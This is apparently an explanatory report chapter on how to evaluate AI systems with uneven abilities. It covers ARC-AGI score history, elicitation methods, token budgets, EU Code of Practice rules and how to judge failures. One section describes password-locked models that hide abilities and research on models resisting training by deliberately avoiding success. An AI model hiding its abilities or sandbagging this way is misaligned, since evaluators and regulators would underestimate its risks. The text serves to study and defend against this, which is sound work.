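Next, people do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, because practical work relies on knowledge that people usually gain through education. That choice probably raises the human median more on tasks that resemble schoolwork than on tasks such as recognising voices, which would slightly change the shape of every system's profile.

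Finally, the evaluator calculates the percentage of people the system outscored on each faculty. A system that outscored 430 of 500 people on memory would be at the 86th percentile. Percentiles avoid one flaw of the jaggedness index, because full marks put a system at or near the top on every test, however widely people's scores vary. But percentiles don't show how far a system surpasses the best person in the sample, so a system that is slightly better gets the same percentile as one that is a hundred times better.

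Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system that scores below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some practical work. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings, though most people would not meet this standard. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. But in a sample of 200, only two people score above that level, so the result would depend heavily on who took part.

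Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and note that many good tests of other faculties are public. Their framework doesn't specify how to combine several task scores into one score per faculty. Speed, creativity and what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, need separate treatment.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But if the system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. Giving the human participants a search engine makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fix this.

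### Skills that developers rarely test

Mineault and colleagues argue that AI systems' skills are uneven partly because some skills lack tests. Developers improve what they can measure and have data for, so other skills lag behind. The researchers call these lagging skills "cognitive dark matter" and name six areas: metacognition, cognitive flexibility (changing approach when the rules change), lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (arriving at a new explanation), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

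Their main evidence comes from the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all from late 2025. They had GPT-5.2 label each benchmark with the most advanced tier of skill it tests. The three tiers are skills that AI has mastered (such as understanding language), skills with partial progress (such as planning), and skills that AI researchers have rarely explored (such as lifelong learning). Nearly all the benchmarks fell in the middle tier. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires cognitive flexibility, and τ²-bench, which tests how well a model cooperates with customers.

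The count is less independent than it looks, because we would expect few benchmarks to test the top tier if it consists of skills that researchers have rarely explored. Mineault and colleagues repeated the labelling 50 times, which measures GPT-5.2's consistency but not its accuracy. The launch documents also include only the tests that developers chose to publish. The conclusion still seems broadly correct, because Burnell and colleagues name several of the same gaps.

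Mineault and colleagues also offer evidence that these skills are weak as well as untested. If a system had a constant risk of failure at every moment and completed half of its tasks at some length, it would complete 0.5⁴, or 6%, of tasks four times as long. Their fitted curves imply about 17% for leading models since GPT-4 and 32% for people. They suggest that people do better because they notice their mistakes and recover. That may be so, but a mixture of strong and weak workers would produce a similar curve, since the weak ones fail early and the strong ones remain.

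### Difficulty, easy tasks and novelty

Within each skill, tasks should run from very easy to very hard. The three imaginary systems from earlier each solve 60% of tasks overall, but C solves everything up to difficulty 6, D solves 60% at every level, and E solves only the tasks above difficulty 4. If the evaluator uses only tasks below 4, C scores 100%, D 60% and E zero. With only tasks above 6, C's and E's scores swap and D's stays at 60%.

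Covering a wide range of difficulty requires more questions. If a system gets about half of 100 equally hard questions right, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is 5 percentage points. If the evaluator spreads those questions evenly over ten levels of difficulty, each level has ten, and the standard error at a level where the system gets about half right is about 16 points.

Evaluators have to deliberately add tasks that people find trivial, because an uneven AI may fail them and exams for humans rarely include them. Exam writers leave such tasks out because a question that every candidate answers correctly is useless for ranking candidates.

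Some tasks should also be unlike anything in the training data, and keeping the questions secret doesn't guarantee this. The random boards on which Bhatia's puzzle model scored 99.9% weren't in its training data, but they closely resembled the boards that were.

### How ARC-AGI scores rose

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. The puzzles use no language and require only basic ideas, such as symmetry and the persistence of objects.

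In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its rules involve several steps, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions, in which the player must explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it.

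| Version | Released | An early AI score | Best model score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard setup |

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 came in jumps. Leading language models had reached only 5% by 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o was current. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* then reported 75.7% for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Ten models in ARC Prize's 2026 table score exactly 98.5%, so ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish between them.

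GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, as Faisal reported.

ARC-AGI-3 scores are easy to misread because they measure efficiency. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the score for the level is:

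Level score = (h / a)²

A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human figure, and later levels count for more. A system that finishes every level of every game using twice as many actions as the human figure scores 25%.

The gap between people and AI in March was very large, but smaller than "100% against 0.5%" suggests. The ARC Prize Foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, although for many games six or more did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, the same score as a player who finishes every level but takes 44% more actions than the human baseline.

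It is harder to decide how much of the rise in ARC scores reflects general ability. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers' training covered the first two versions of the benchmark heavily, whether on purpose or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours for ARC's numbered squares although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or the colours. A developer can also have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until the training set covers nearly every kind of puzzle. Software around the model can raise a score too. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), the startup Poetiq reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about 15 points above the previous best, and needed to change the prompt and code to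 do so.

Results from the 2026 competition show that an ARC-AGI-2 score need not come from a broadly capable system. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than the previous year's winning score on the private puzzles. The best private score in 2026 was 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a much larger open model, and attributes this score to many design and training choices that worked together.

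To make ARC-AGI-3 harder to prepare for, its designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. They also deliberately made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones. Developers could still prepare by training on thousands of invented games. But there is some evidence of general skill from outside the benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. On ARC-AGI-3 itself, ARC Prize reports that by September GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The models have clearly become much better at learning unfamiliar games, but evaluators should test separately how far that extends to unfamiliar work.

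### Which tests get attention

ARC Prize designs its tests around the remaining gaps between AI and people, and replaces a version once models master it. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Targeting these gaps is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a poor way to sample a system's abilities. Suppose a system would pass 950 of 1,000 possible tests. If researchers publish only tests from the 50 it would fail, every new benchmark will show a failure.

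Journalists add to the effect because failures by leading models are newsworthy. In spring 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covered an analysis of 160 ARC-AGI-3 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The errors were real, but newer models passed 60% within months.

Developers stop reporting tests that their models have mastered, as Mineault and colleagues found when they compared the late-2025 launches with GPT-4's. An evaluator who relies on recent benchmarks will therefore see few of the tasks that models do well, and may not notice if a new model gets worse at one of them. Developers also choose which results to publicise. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI highlighted GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the higher of its scores in two setups, but reported no result for the model on GDPval, a test of economically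 useful work.

### Finding the empty cells

A coverage table shows such gaps before anyone calculates an average. The evaluator gives each skill a row and each difficulty level a column, then fills in the tests. The scores below are for an imaginary system.

| Skill | Easy for most adults | Harder for most adults |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM-8K: 98 | AIME 2025: 95 |
| Working out new rules | ARC-AGI-1: 97 | ARC-AGI-2: 90 |
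| Judging its own work | No test | Finding errors in its own proofs: 85 |

Tasks for the empty cell might include noticing that a website the system has built is boring, or that its report is far too long. With a person, the evaluator could reasonably assume that anyone who finds subtle errors in proofs will notice these things too. That assumption is unsafe with an uneven system, as seen with Bhatia's model, but the evaluator can't conclude that the system fails such tasks either.

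The missing score also makes the summary scores uncertain. The five known scores average 93, but reporting 93 for the whole table assumes that the missing score is also 93. The average of all six could be anywhere from 77.5 to 94.2. The lowest score could be anywhere from 0 to 85, so the evaluator can't certify that the system scores at least 50 on every skill. If other systems that are better at mathematics are usually also better at judging their own work, the evaluator can estimate the missing score from the mathematics score, but this estimate is least reliable for a system with an unusual profile.

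Until someone writes and runs the missing tests, the evaluator should limit the claim to mathematics, new rules and checking proofs, and should not recommend the system for work that nobody will review.

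## Drawing out a system's best performance

A system can fail a well-chosen task that it is able to do. It may run out of computation halfway, or give the right answer in a format that the marking program can't read. Elicitation means finding the conditions in which a system performs best. It matters most for uneven systems, because poor conditions usually lower some scores much more than others. The evaluator may then mistake a fault in the test for a weakness in the system.

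Elicitation can improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training, according to research cited in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests leading models.

### From cheap steps to expensive ones

The evaluator starts with the cheapest changes, repeats the tasks after each one and keeps whatever helps.

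| Step | Main cost | Weakness it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the prompt and answer format | Time spent reading failed answers | Misread instructions; right answers marked wrong |
| Supply tools and a scaffold | Engineering time | Slips in arithmetic, forgotten details, missing facts |
| Allow more inference compute | Money for each run | Long tasks left half-finished |
| Allow repeated attempts | Money for each attempt, and a way to pick the right answer | Skills that work only some of the time |
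| Fine-tune the model | Access to its parameters, plus good examples or a reliable checker | Abilities that the model has but doesn't use when asked |

Answer formats can be very strict. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The benchmark accepts an answer only as a short program, without comments, that returns the result within 30 seconds. A model that finds the right number but writes it in a sentence gets no marks.

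The evaluator should compare prompts on practice tasks, then run the real test with only the best one. Suppose a system's true score on a 100-question test is 50% with each of 20 prompts. If chance affects each result separately, the best of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average, purely through luck.

Tools can make up for a weakness in practice, even if the model still has it without them. The AI Security Institute gives models a command line or internet access, and sometimes has several copies of a model criticise one another's work. Scaffolds can also make a large difference, as they did on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

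Longer runs soon become expensive. McFadyen and colleagues found cost limits in earlier work ranging from $2 for a software task to about $80 for a simulated attack on a company network. At $80 a run, five runs at each of 100 tasks would cost $40,000 per model.

Repeated attempts help an unreliable system. If it has a one-in-five chance of solving a task, ten independent attempts will include at least one success 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time, though someone still has to recognise the right answer among the ten. A score of 20% can also mean that the system always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts add nothing.

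Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples of the task. It can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't, but it can also teach the model new ones. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives the example of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Even GPT-2 could probably learn to behave differently whenever the date 2024 appears in a prompt, but that wouldn't show it had the skill before training. An evaluator can reduce this risk by training on tasks that differ from the test tasks, but the less the tasks have in common, the less likely the training is to bring out the ability being tested.

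The evaluator can stop when further spending no longer raises the score. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it:

Growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Growth of less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens is treated as a plateau. If a system's score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million, it is growing by 1.5 / log₁₀(2) ≈ 5 points per tenfold increase, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million stopped too early.

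This rule needs many runs, because one lucky run can make a plateau look like growth. With 12 tasks and five runs per task, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score and 5.5 to the growth rate.

### What more computation bought

Most of the McFadyen study's researchers work at the AI Security Institute. The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many subjects), TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems) and HealthBench (medical conversations). The study also includes earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, one with 71 separate challenges and the other a single simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps. These results bring the total to 12 models.

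Each model ran five times on every task, with a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. Whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if another model judged that it kept submitting the same answer.

The researchers ran the whole experiment on the five main benchmarks under two conditions. In one, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement. All the hacking results came from runs with feedback.

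The table shows how much scores rose between the usual published token limit and the study's much larger one. The ± figure is the spread across models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Study's limit | Average gain in points | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 8.3 | 15.5 |
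| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

These gains are hard to compare because the token limit rose 625-fold on HealthBench but only 37% on TerminalBench. If growth was steady, each tenfold increase in tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on both software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond the usual limits. That looks right for SWE-Bench Pro but doubtful for TerminalBench, where all six models were still improving when they reached 10 million tokens.

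On the 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the simulated attack, three of five models were still improving at the largest budget. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual limit for every model. This may be because more thinking doesn't supply missing medical knowledge, because the scaffold was a poor fit, or because GPT-4o-mini, the older model that marked the answers, couldn't tell good answers from better ones.

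Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while later ones generally kept improving, which helps explain the wide spread in the table. The chance of solving a FrontierMath problem of average difficulty in at least two runs rose by about 63 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, compared with about 4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore underestimate new models more than old ones and make progress look slower than it was.

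The FrontierMath figures are the least certain because they come from only 12 problems. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so the exact gains probably don't apply to today's leading systems. But the setup still matters for those systems, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

Allowing more than one submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by trying every option. Feedback may still have helped models guess answers with few plausible values, such as small whole numbers.

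The scoring was generous because it gave a run credit if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no feedback and moved on to a wrong answer. Someone using the model would see only one final answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. Some of the gain is therefore available only to people who can check answers, such as a hacker who can see whether a break-in worked. Patients usually can't tell whether a diagnosis is right.

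### Why the budget changes the shape of a profile

Suppose a system scores 50 on both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench at the usual token limits. With the study's average gains at the larger limits, its score on Humanity's Last Exam would rise to 62 and its HealthBench score would stay at 50, so its smooth profile would become uneven. If it had started with 40 and 52, the same gains would have closed the gap.

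Performance also depends on how the evaluator divides the tokens among runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The figures are percentages averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 |
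| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 |

HealthBench moves from fourth place to first, and the gap between the best and worst results narrows from 26 points to 18. HealthBench's exact place is somewhat arbitrary. An answer counted as a success if it beat the study's median score, and a stricter pass mark would have put HealthBench lower. But its rise of 28 points, compared with 3 on FrontierMath, is too large to dismiss.

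Splitting the token budget across several runs improved results on HealthBench once the total reached about 23,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro only once it reached about 23 million. HealthBench's medical answers are short, so starting again uses few tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

An evaluator can use the same setup for every skill or tune the setup for each one. A shared setup makes skills easier to compare, though it will suit some better than others. Separate tuning comes closer to the system's real limits, but the profile then also reflects where the evaluator worked hardest. For example, an evaluator who spends a month on hacking and an afternoon on music could make a system look much better at hacking when it is about equally capable at both. The best compromise is probably to use a shared setup for the whole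 profile, then put extra effort into the skills that matter most to the claim and report those results separately.

Evaluators should report each score with the budget used and how fast the score was still rising as the budget increased. A score of 62 is an estimate of what the system can do in that setup if it has levelled off, but only a lower bound if it is still rising. Evaluators should do the same for the human baseline, because a system given 10 million tokens will look stronger against people who had ten minutes than against people who had a week.

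Published scores rarely come with enough detail to compare them at the same budget. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't state how many submissions a model could make. An evaluator who builds a profile from developers' announcements is probably mixing scores from different budgets without knowing it.

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

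Evaluators can't normally check whether elicitation has worked, because they don't know what the system can do. Some researchers avoided this problem by taking models with a known ability and training them to show it only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover a hidden ability completely. Training on one hidden ability could also recover others, including some locked with different passwords. They warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good examples aren't available, for instance because the model is better at the task than the people who would write them. In an uneven system, this problem arises with its strongest skills, where an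 underestimate could be most dangerous.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) introduced a type of model whose hidden ability was harder to recover than that of an ordinary password-locked model. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked for both types. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, failed on both. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the new model's ability. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have judged its multiple-choice skills correctly but wrongly recorded a weakness in programming. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

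These experiments are encouraging for fine-tuning, but they involved abilities that researchers had hidden on purpose. Redwood Research points out that an ability hidden for some other reason might respond differently. Researchers can also test recovery only up to a level of performance they have already seen, so the method can't show whether a model has abilities beyond that. Later work has turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and training strengthens whatever succeeds. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), the case for safety is stronger if a dangerous ability doesn't appear even after such training, unless the model resisted the training by avoiding attempts that would have succeeded.

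### Showing an ability and ruling one out

One success is enough to show that a system can do a task, if the evaluator has excluded luck and leaked answers. To rule an ability out, the evaluator would have to show that no prompt, tool or budget leads to success, and nobody can try them all.

Even within a single setup, a few failures don't show that a system can't do a task. If a system fails in all five runs, its true chance of success per run could still be as high as 45%, because a system with that chance fails five times in a row about 5% of the time. It takes about 300 straight failures to lower that limit to 1%. These limits apply only to the setup tested, and the system might do better with better tools. McFadyen and colleagues accordingly describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computation can achieve.

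Safety decisions still need an upper bound on a system's capability. Redwood Research makes the problem more manageable by considering only what could happen in one particular deployment, and it distinguishes two risks in that setting.

The first risk is that a person gets more out of the model than the evaluators did. Evaluators can address this by comparing their resources with an attacker's. If 100 full-time contractors try to misuse the model and fail, a lone attacker with less skill and time will probably fail too. That conclusion becomes less reliable as scaffolds and training methods improve, so developers have to repeat the test. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can restrict it if a later test goes badly. Once people have downloaded the model's parameters, the developer can't take them back, and no team of contractors can try everything the whole research community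 might.

The other risk is that the model does something in real use that it never did in testing. To address this, the developer fine-tunes the model on some dangerous tasks and tests it on others. The result is a convincing upper limit only if whatever limited the model's performance in the test also limited it in training, and the training removed that limitation. Redwood Research gives several reasons why this might fail even if the model isn't deliberately underperforming. If there are only ten dangerous tasks, split evenly between training and testing, the most important one may not resemble any task in the training set. Human examples may also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the experts could make them worse.

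An uneven profile weakens the argument further because it makes it less likely that training on one dangerous task will bring out the model's ability at another, which the developer has to assume. It is safer to rely on a wide margin below the danger threshold than on a precise estimate of the model's limit. If a system becomes dangerous at a score of 80, moderate errors in elicitation don't matter when the best score so far is 40, but they do when it is 75.

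### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Elicitation is also a regulatory matter in Europe. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with what the Act calls "systemic risk". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

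*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, a term it defines as going "beyond best practice". The methods must minimise the risk that evaluators underestimate the model or that it deceives them. Examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting inference compute, scaffolds and tools.

The chapter sets two minimum standards. Evaluators must match the elicitation skills of the people who could plausibly misuse the model, which is much the same comparison of resources that Redwood Research proposes. They must also test the model the way people are expected to use it, including its tools and scaffold. A company deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a safety margin for incomplete elicitation.

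Companies must give the EU's AI Office a description of their elicitation methods, all relevant results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a formatting error spoiled one answer in ten, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

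According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), some developers had already reported flexible token limits in hacking tests and success rates over five attempts in some tests related to weapons of mass destruction.

The Code's section on elicitation doesn't specify a token budget or a rule for when to stop testing. Two companies could follow it in good faith, test similar models at 1 million and 50 million tokens, and report very different hacking abilities. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that developers don't have to disclose such choices as decisions, including what they count as a conclusive test and when they stop testing. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to describe their methods and justify their safety margins. But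 a company can accurately report a budget of 1 million tokens without explaining why it stopped there. The AI Office could ask for the growth rate at the largest budget of each test, which companies could easily calculate from runs they have already done.

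## Deciding whether a failure shows a missing ability

A system will fail some tasks even after careful elicitation. The evaluator then has to decide which failures show a missing ability and which are false low scores caused by the task or the setup.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long had to decide whether a failure by an infant or animal shows a missing ability. They use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance and competence, which is close to what AI evaluators call capability. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

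Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should judge machines' failures in the same way, and gives one example of each kind of failure. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They seem to have known that things fall but lacked the hand control to show it.

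The other example comes from chimpanzees, which don't learn to speak even when raised among English speakers. This might only mean that their vocal tracts can't make the sounds, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it was safer to conclude that he lacked the ability.

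Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define a machine's competence as its computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They observe that AI researchers often question whether a good score shows competence, but almost always accept a bad score as evidence that competence is missing. In one study they discuss, people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the task. When another researcher added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

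*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that linguists often ignore human errors when they assess competence but count similar errors against models. An evaluator has to treat humans and models the same way, either excusing such errors or counting them.

### Can anyone prove that a system lacks an ability?

One objection is that if a failure never proves that an ability is missing, a system's defenders can always say the system would have succeeded under other conditions.

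In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin suggest that most practitioners think a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. On this view, no number of failures can show that a model lacks a capability. The view also credits models with abilities they may lack. For example, if a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

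Harding and Sharadin's own definition adds the condition that the model must reliably succeed when it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to add if addition is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions. An evaluator can test this by changing the question. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while replacing "What is" with "What is the sum of" should not. A model that has been told to output 57 fails this test because it still gives 57 when the number changes.

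The extra condition deals with lucky successes, but it also lets the defenders dismiss any failure by saying the model wasn't trying. Harding and Sharadin limit this by having the evaluator decide in advance what counts as trying. The evaluator then runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that weren't attempts, and concludes that the model lacks the ability if it isn't reliable under any of these conditions. The number of discarded answers matters. If a model tries on 10 questions out of 100 and gets 9 right, it has succeeded in 90% of its attempts, but we have learned very little about the other 90 questions.

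A system that fails under every condition tested might still succeed under others, but the evaluator can at least make a claim that someone could disprove, such as "the system can't do this with any of these six prompts, these tools and this budget". Anyone who thinks a seventh prompt would work can test it.

### Five checks

An evaluator can work through a failure in five steps, deciding beforehand what will count as success at each one.

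| Step | If the system now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item | It can do the task unreliably, or it guessed | Bad luck is an unlikely cause |
| Reword it without changing the problem | The original wording caused the failure | Wording is an unlikely cause |
| Remove side demands, such as reading an image or writing a long answer | The side demand caused the failure | The difficulty is probably in the main task |
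| Try other items with the same structure | The weakness is narrow, or the original item is faulty | The weakness covers this kind of problem |
| Supply the piece that seems to be missing | It lacked that piece and has the rest | It lacks something else, or the evaluator guessed wrong |

Repeating the task unchanged comes first because it provides a baseline for the later steps. If a system succeeds in two of ten attempts at the original task and three of ten at a reworded version, the rewording probably made no difference.

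Some failures persist over many attempts. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) gave a model 128 attempts at each problem from the 2025 and 2026 AIME mathematics competitions. It solved 6.67% of the 2025 problems and none of the 2026 ones. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 12% in 128 attempts, and bad luck is a poor explanation for the model's lower scores. They then identified which combinations of steps the model handled badly, including counting and keeping track of constraints, and trained it on examples that used them. Both scores rose to 26.67%. Some of the new successes may be lucky guesses, but the model most likely lacked an ability before the training and learned part of it.

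The same researchers met a failure of the opposite kind. Extra training had cut a model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 47%, to 25.14, which looked like a collapse in reasoning. When the researchers read the answers, they saw that the model often gave the right one and then kept writing, which disrupted the scoring. A fault in the training had left out the signal that teaches a model where to stop. They restored the signal without changing the training data, and the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

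Stopping at the right place is a side demand, and so is answering in a particular form. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment that tested the same models' grammar in two ways. In one test, researchers showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to reply with the number of the better sentence. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. The second test often gave better results, because a model can follow the rules of grammar without being good at answering questions about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from false-belief tests, which ask what a person with outdated information will think. A model trained only to imitate text may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign the right probabilities to the possible answers. Giving a long answer can also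 be a side demand, which was one of the issues in the dispute over Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*.

It isn't always clear what counts as a side demand. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a shuffled order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

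Millière and Rathkopf treat something as a side demand if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Counting seems to meet both conditions. People also have to keep track of positions in the shuffled alphabet, but they can look back at it, so counting probably lowers their performance less than a model's.

Whether a failure shows a missing ability depends on the claim the evaluator wrote down before testing. If the claim is that the system can reason by analogy, the evaluator can fairly supply a counting tool. If the claim is that the system can solve unfamiliar puzzles without help, counting is part of what is being tested, and a counting error is evidence against the claim.

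Supplying a missing piece may also give away the answer. To check for this, evaluators can give the same help to a much weaker system. If that system then succeeds too, the help probably gave away the answer.

### Taking apart a score of 20%

Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks and the marking program scores it at 20%. The evaluator reads the 80 results marked as failures and sorts them.

| Result | Tasks |
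|---|---|
| Marked correct | 20 |
| Right answer in the wrong format | 25 |
| Ran out of tokens before answering | 30 |
| Finished, readable and wrong | 25 |

Correcting the format errors raises the score to 45%. The 30 unfinished tasks could all be failures or all be successes, so the score with an adequate token budget is somewhere between 45% and 75%. Hard tasks tend to use more tokens, so the unfinished tasks are probably harder than the rest, and reporting only the 70 finished tasks (45 out of 70, or 64%) would probably overstate the score.

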